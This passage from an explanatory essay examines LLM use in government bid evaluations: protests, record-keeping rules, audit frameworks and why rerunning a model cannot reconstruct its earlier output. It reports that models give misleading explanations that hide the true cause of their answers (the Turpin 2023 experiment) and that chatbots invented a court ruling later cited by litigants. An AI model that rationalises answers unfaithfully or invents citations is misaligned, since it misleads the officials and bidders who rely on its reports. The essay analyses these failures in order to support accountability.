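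Timm says Salient dropped the argument for lack of evidence. That is plausible, but the footnote records only that Salient didn't answer. Proof of AI use might not have helped Salient, because its price was $78 million higher than the winner's. The GAO concluded that Salient would have had no substantial chance of winning even if its two lowest ratings had been the highest possible.

The agency's answer could be true under any of the four kinds of AI help, from checking forms to proposing scores. For example, human evaluators can assess a bid after reading an AI summary of it, or start from a list of weaknesses that an LLM proposed.

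Even a bidder that knows an agency used AI may be unable to check what it did. According to Burr & Forman, US Special Operations Command told bidders about its tool but called it "an output-only system", whose reports it doesn't save. If an evaluator copies a weakness that the AI wrongly found in a bid into the official evaluation, there will be no saved report to show where it came from.

To win a protest over an agency's use of AI, a bidder has to show that the tool made a mistake and that the mistake affected the award. The best evidence is the tool's output, which only the agency has, if anyone kept it. If an evaluator used a private chatbot account, the agency may never have had a record. Burr & Forman suggest asking about AI in the debriefing, where an agency explains a loss to the bidder, but the agency can give a vague answer. If the bidder protests on suspicion, the agency can deny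 the claim in a sentence, and the bidder has no evidence to rebut the denial. Because claims fail without the output, agencies have little reason to start keeping it.

The general rules on records don't clearly solve this. US agencies must document the strengths, weaknesses and risks behind an evaluation. But the GAO has long let agencies discard individual evaluators' notes as long as the final report explains the findings, and an agency could argue that an AI summary is just another working note. The comparison is weak, because the agency can ask an evaluator what a lost note meant, but nobody can recover an unsaved summary by asking the LLM.

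EU law is more promising. Article 84 of the procurement directive requires authorities to keep enough documentation to justify their decisions at every stage, including records of internal deliberations, for at least three years after the award. An AI summary that evaluators relied on arguably belongs in those records. But the article doesn't mention AI output, and no court appears to have applied it to an LLM.

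A lawsuit might force an American agency to disclose more. Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told Federal News Network that if TRAX's case survives a motion to dismiss, discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other, could show how the Army used AI. This may be optimistic, because in bid protests the court normally reviews only the file the agency had when it made its decision. Under a 2009 appeals court ruling, Axiom Resource Management v. United States, a judge may add evidence only if the court can't review the decision effectively without it. TRAX could argue that its case meets that test, since the file doesn't show who or what wrote the findings.

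A losing bidder may do better by challenging an agency's failure to explain its decision than by trying to prove that the agency used AI. In January 2026, the GAO upheld protests by Amentum and SOS International against a Defense Intelligence Agency award. SmallGovCon's *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency’s Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation* uses the case to show what makes a protest succeed. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts that the first successful protest over an LLM evaluation will probably also depend on poor documentation.

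But LLMs are especially good at producing documentation. Tillipman warns that an AI-assisted file can look more complete but mean less, because precise tables and ratings hide the absence of human judgement. American courts have held that an official must do more than "parrot back" the bids' strengths and weaknesses. An LLM can write text that looks like independent analysis, so a thin file may no longer be a useful sign of a careless evaluation, in which case the source of the text will matter more.

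### What a sufficient record contains

A good record lets an outsider follow a finding from the bid to the award without having to trust the software or the official. For an evaluation that uses an LLM, it would contain at least this:

| Item | What to keep | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version, its settings, and the time of each run | Whether every bid went through the same system |
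| Instructions | The full text given to the model | Whether it matches the published criteria |
| Documents supplied | The exact files, and any passages that search software selected from them | Whether the model received the whole of each bid |
| Raw output | Every answer before editing, including answers that nobody used | What the tool wrote |
| Later edits | Each change, with its author and time | Whether a person corrected a mistake or introduced one |
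| Check against the bid | For each finding, the official's name, the page and the result | Whether anyone verified it |
| Access logs | Who opened the bids, the tool and its settings, and when | Whether someone looked early or changed the settings midway |

Reviewers can easily overlook the documents supplied to the model. The Veterans Affairs tool gave its model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. ProPublica could report this because it had the code, and the tool's output alone would not have revealed it.

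Unused answers matter because an official can run the tool repeatedly and keep the answer that suits a favoured caterer. Each answer might look reasonable alone, but if the log showed nine runs for Brook and one for Larch, an auditor would ask why. The EU directive already requires systems that receive bids to make improper access detectable, so authorities have some experience with such logs.

Someone outside the evaluation should store the record, ideally with a digital fingerprint of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one letter of the file changes the code, so an auditor can tell whether anyone altered the file later.

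This record has one large gap, because it contains the tool's findings but not the strengths the tool missed. Evaluators should therefore also record which parts of each bid they read in full. If nobody read the annex that mentions Larch's dietitian, even a perfect log of the tool's output wouldn't help Larch.

### One false weakness, from the bid to the award

In the contest for the northern schools, Larch beats Brook by 87.5 points to 87 when evaluators read the full bids. Suppose the city instead has an LLM list each bid's strengths and weaknesses. On page 12, in a section about invoices, Larch writes that its accounts team "mirrors the city's three school areas". Under reliable delivery, the tool reports:

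> Weakness: Larch will mirror the city's current delivery rounds and has no plan of its own for delays (p. 12).

An evaluator takes off two points for this. Larch's delivery score falls from 16 to 14, its total falls to 85.5, and it loses.

The mistake is easiest to catch when the weakness is checked against the bid. To complete the record, an official must open page 12 and copy out the words that support the weakness. She finds only a paragraph about invoices and marks the weakness as unsupported, so it never reaches the evaluators. A claim that something is missing needs a second check, so she also searches the rest of the bid for any mention of delays. She finds on page 31 that the bid provides for a spare van and a relief driver.

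If she skips the check, her entry stays blank, and the panel's chair can refuse to sign the score sheet until she fills it in. If she instead marks all 30 findings as confirmed without opening Larch's bid, an auditor can see that in the access log.

As a further safeguard, the city can send Larch the findings about its bid, with page numbers, when it announces the award. Larch knows what is on page 12 and can object during the waiting period before the city signs the contract. It doesn't have to prove that AI was involved or explain how an LLM confused invoices with deliveries.

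The raw output and the edits then show where the mistake came from. If the log shows that an evaluator added the weakness, the city has no reason to distrust the tool's other findings. If the tool wrote it, the city should recheck every finding the tool produced for that tender. With a record like this, the Army could quickly settle whether software wrote the weakness assigned to TRAX.

Larch can also show harm more easily than TRAX could. The city adds up points, so it is clear that Larch would have won with two more points. The Army's tradeoff had no formula, so the GAO had to judge the effect of the weakness from the official's written explanation. If an LLM had drafted that explanation, its omission of the weakness would be poor evidence that the weakness hadn't influenced the official.

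### Why running the model again is not enough

An agency that saved nothing might offer to run the same bid through the same tool again, but the new answer may be different even if nobody is hiding anything. An LLM writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, and it usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. If "adequate" has a 48% chance and "weak" has 45%, one run can pick "adequate" and another "weak", and the text that follows can then differ too.

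Developers can make the software always choose the most likely piece of text, but its answers can still differ from one run to the next. Computers round numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling at that moment. When two words are nearly tied, a tiny difference is enough to change which one the software chooses. The vendor may also have replaced the model since the original evaluation.

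Suppose a tool wrongly reports a particular weakness in a bid in one run out of 20. The chance that ten new runs will all avoid this error is about 60% (0.95¹⁰), so ten clean runs would be weak evidence about whether the tool made it the first time. A run that repeated the error would show only that the tool could have made it the first time. Repeated runs are still useful before a tender, because they show how often the tool's assessment of the same bid changes.

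Asking the model to explain its output can't replace the record either. The model has no log of its earlier calculations, so it generates a new, plausible explanation. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. That text is worth saving, but PubKGroup cites studies showing that it doesn't necessarily relate to the final output, so it is unlikely to count as an agency's own documented judgement.

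Turpin and colleagues showed in a 2023 experiment that such explanations can be misleading. They gave LLMs multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave other reasons for the answer and almost never mentioned the pattern. The explanations from a tool that favours well-known caterers could likewise attribute each score to menus and vans.

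The stated reasons are still useful as claims that someone can check. For example, a reader can check whether page 12 describes delivery rounds without knowing how the model came to write that it does.

### What public auditors ask for

Auditors can request files without first accusing anyone, so they don't face the same circular problem as bidders. In 2021 the GAO published an accountability framework for AI, with questions for auditors on governance, data, performance and monitoring. Auditors applying it to the city's tool would ask who is responsible for the tool, where its data come from, how the city measures its accuracy, and whether anyone watches for changes once it is in use. The framework also calls for procedures for human supervision.

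The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom first published a joint guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, in 2020. It suggests what auditors should request and test at each stage of a model's life, from project planning through data and development to everyday use. The offices wrote it for models that an agency trains on its own data, such as one that selects tax returns for inspection. An auditor can ask for that data and perhaps rebuild the model.

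A city that rents an LLM from a large company has no training data to hand over, and no audit office could rebuild the model. The auditor has to judge the tool by its outputs, so keeping them matters even more than it did for the older systems.

The American and European guides both cover a system as a whole, but a bidder cares about a single sentence in its evaluation. A tool could have a responsible owner, careful monitoring and 98% accuracy and still report the nonexistent weakness that lost Larch the contract. Auditors therefore also need the records of individual tenders. They could check a random sample of 60 AI findings from the city's recent tenders against the bids. If three had no support, the true rate of false findings would probably be between 1% and 14%. That range is wide, but no agency has published even that much about its evaluation tools.

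Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US federal agencies, have started examining how agencies manage AI. In May 2026, the Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported that the department lacked adequate controls over approved AI uses, according to Timm. The inspector general also warned that a poor inventory increased the risk of staff using unapproved tools. In July, the inspector general at the Department of Health and Human Services announced an audit of that department's AI governance. Neither inquiry is specifically about evaluating bids, but a good inventory would also help auditors who want to test bid evaluation tools, because they first have to know which tools exist.

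Audits usually come too late to help the losing bidder. An audit published two years after the award may improve the next tender, but by then the winner will have delivered much of the work. Bidders notice mistakes sooner, and each has a strong reason to read the findings about its own bid closely.

### Cost, secrecy and the fear of more protests

Storing the record costs very little. The text of 20 bids of 300 pages each takes up less space than a short video, and the authority has to keep the bids anyway. The main expense is staff time. If a tool produces ten findings per bid and each takes three minutes to verify, checking 20 bids takes ten hours. That is trivial for a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but for a small purchase with three short bids, officials would do better to read the bids without the tool.

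Vendors' licences often restrict access to internal logs, but the city can keep most of the record itself by saving its instructions, the files it sent and the answers it received. It needs the vendor's help mainly to identify the exact version of the model and to see any instructions the vendor added.

Confidentiality is a more serious objection, because evaluation records contain rivals' prices and methods. The GAO already deals with this through protective orders, which let a protester's outside lawyers see material they may not show their client. TRAX's lawyers could cite specific passages of Southwest Range's proposal under such an order. The EU Court of Justice ruled in a 2021 case about a Lithuanian waste contract that an authority must balance the protection of business secrets against a bidder's right to an effective challenge. The authority can, for example, disclose a neutral summary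 of the essential content.

An authority could therefore give each bidder the AI findings about its own bid, which reveal nothing about its rivals. A protester's lawyers could see the findings about the winning bid under a protective order, and auditors could see everything. Some officials may want to keep the AI's instructions secret so that firms can't tailor their next bids to the software. The authority can at least wait until after the award to release them. If firms could still use them to gain points without improving their offers, the tool wasn't measuring the published criteria very well.

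Agencies also fear that disclosure will invite more protests. They have some reason to worry about losing one because, although the GAO can only recommend a remedy, just one federal agency declined to follow its protest recommendations in fiscal 2025, according to GAO figures. LLMs also make complaints easier to write. Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* describes five cases at the Court of Federal Claims in which people without lawyers misused AI. All five failed, and in two of them the litigants cited the same nonexistent ruling, Tucker v. United States. The court suggested that both AI programs had invented the name from the Tucker Act, which gives the court its jurisdiction.

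Many complaints already fail because the bidder can't show harm. TRAX lost at the GAO for this reason, and so did Southwest Range in another case with the roles reversed. Southwest Range protested an award to TRAX, and the GAO found a clear error in the evaluation but denied the protest because the error hadn't hurt Southwest Range's chances. A bidder protesting a harmless AI mistake would face the same obstacle. If disclosure led to more protests over harmful mistakes, that would be a benefit, because bidders should protest those.

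Secrecy can also encourage protests. A bidder that receives a false criticism and no explanation may distrust the rest of the evaluation, as TRAX did. Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer at Protorae Law, expects contractors to start pressing agencies about AI whatever happens in TRAX's case. He told Federal News Network that agencies will probably reveal "a little bit, but not a lot". Nobody has measured whether openness about AI would lead to more protests or fewer.

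A US proposal from June 2026 would give some protesters a redacted copy of the award decision, the document in which the official explains the choice. A 2017 law already requires the Defense Department to do this for its largest contracts. Bidders can see from this document which strengths decided the award and whether the reasoning follows the published criteria. Some will probably conclude that they lost fairly, which would save everyone the cost of a protest.

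The redacted decision would not by itself show what an AI tool did. TRAX's lawyers cited the Army's award decision, which runs to at least 41 pages, but TRAX still says it doesn't know whether a person or a program identified Southwest Range's strengths. The proposal would help more if agencies also had to state in the award decision which AI tools the evaluators used, for which tasks, and who checked the findings against the bids.
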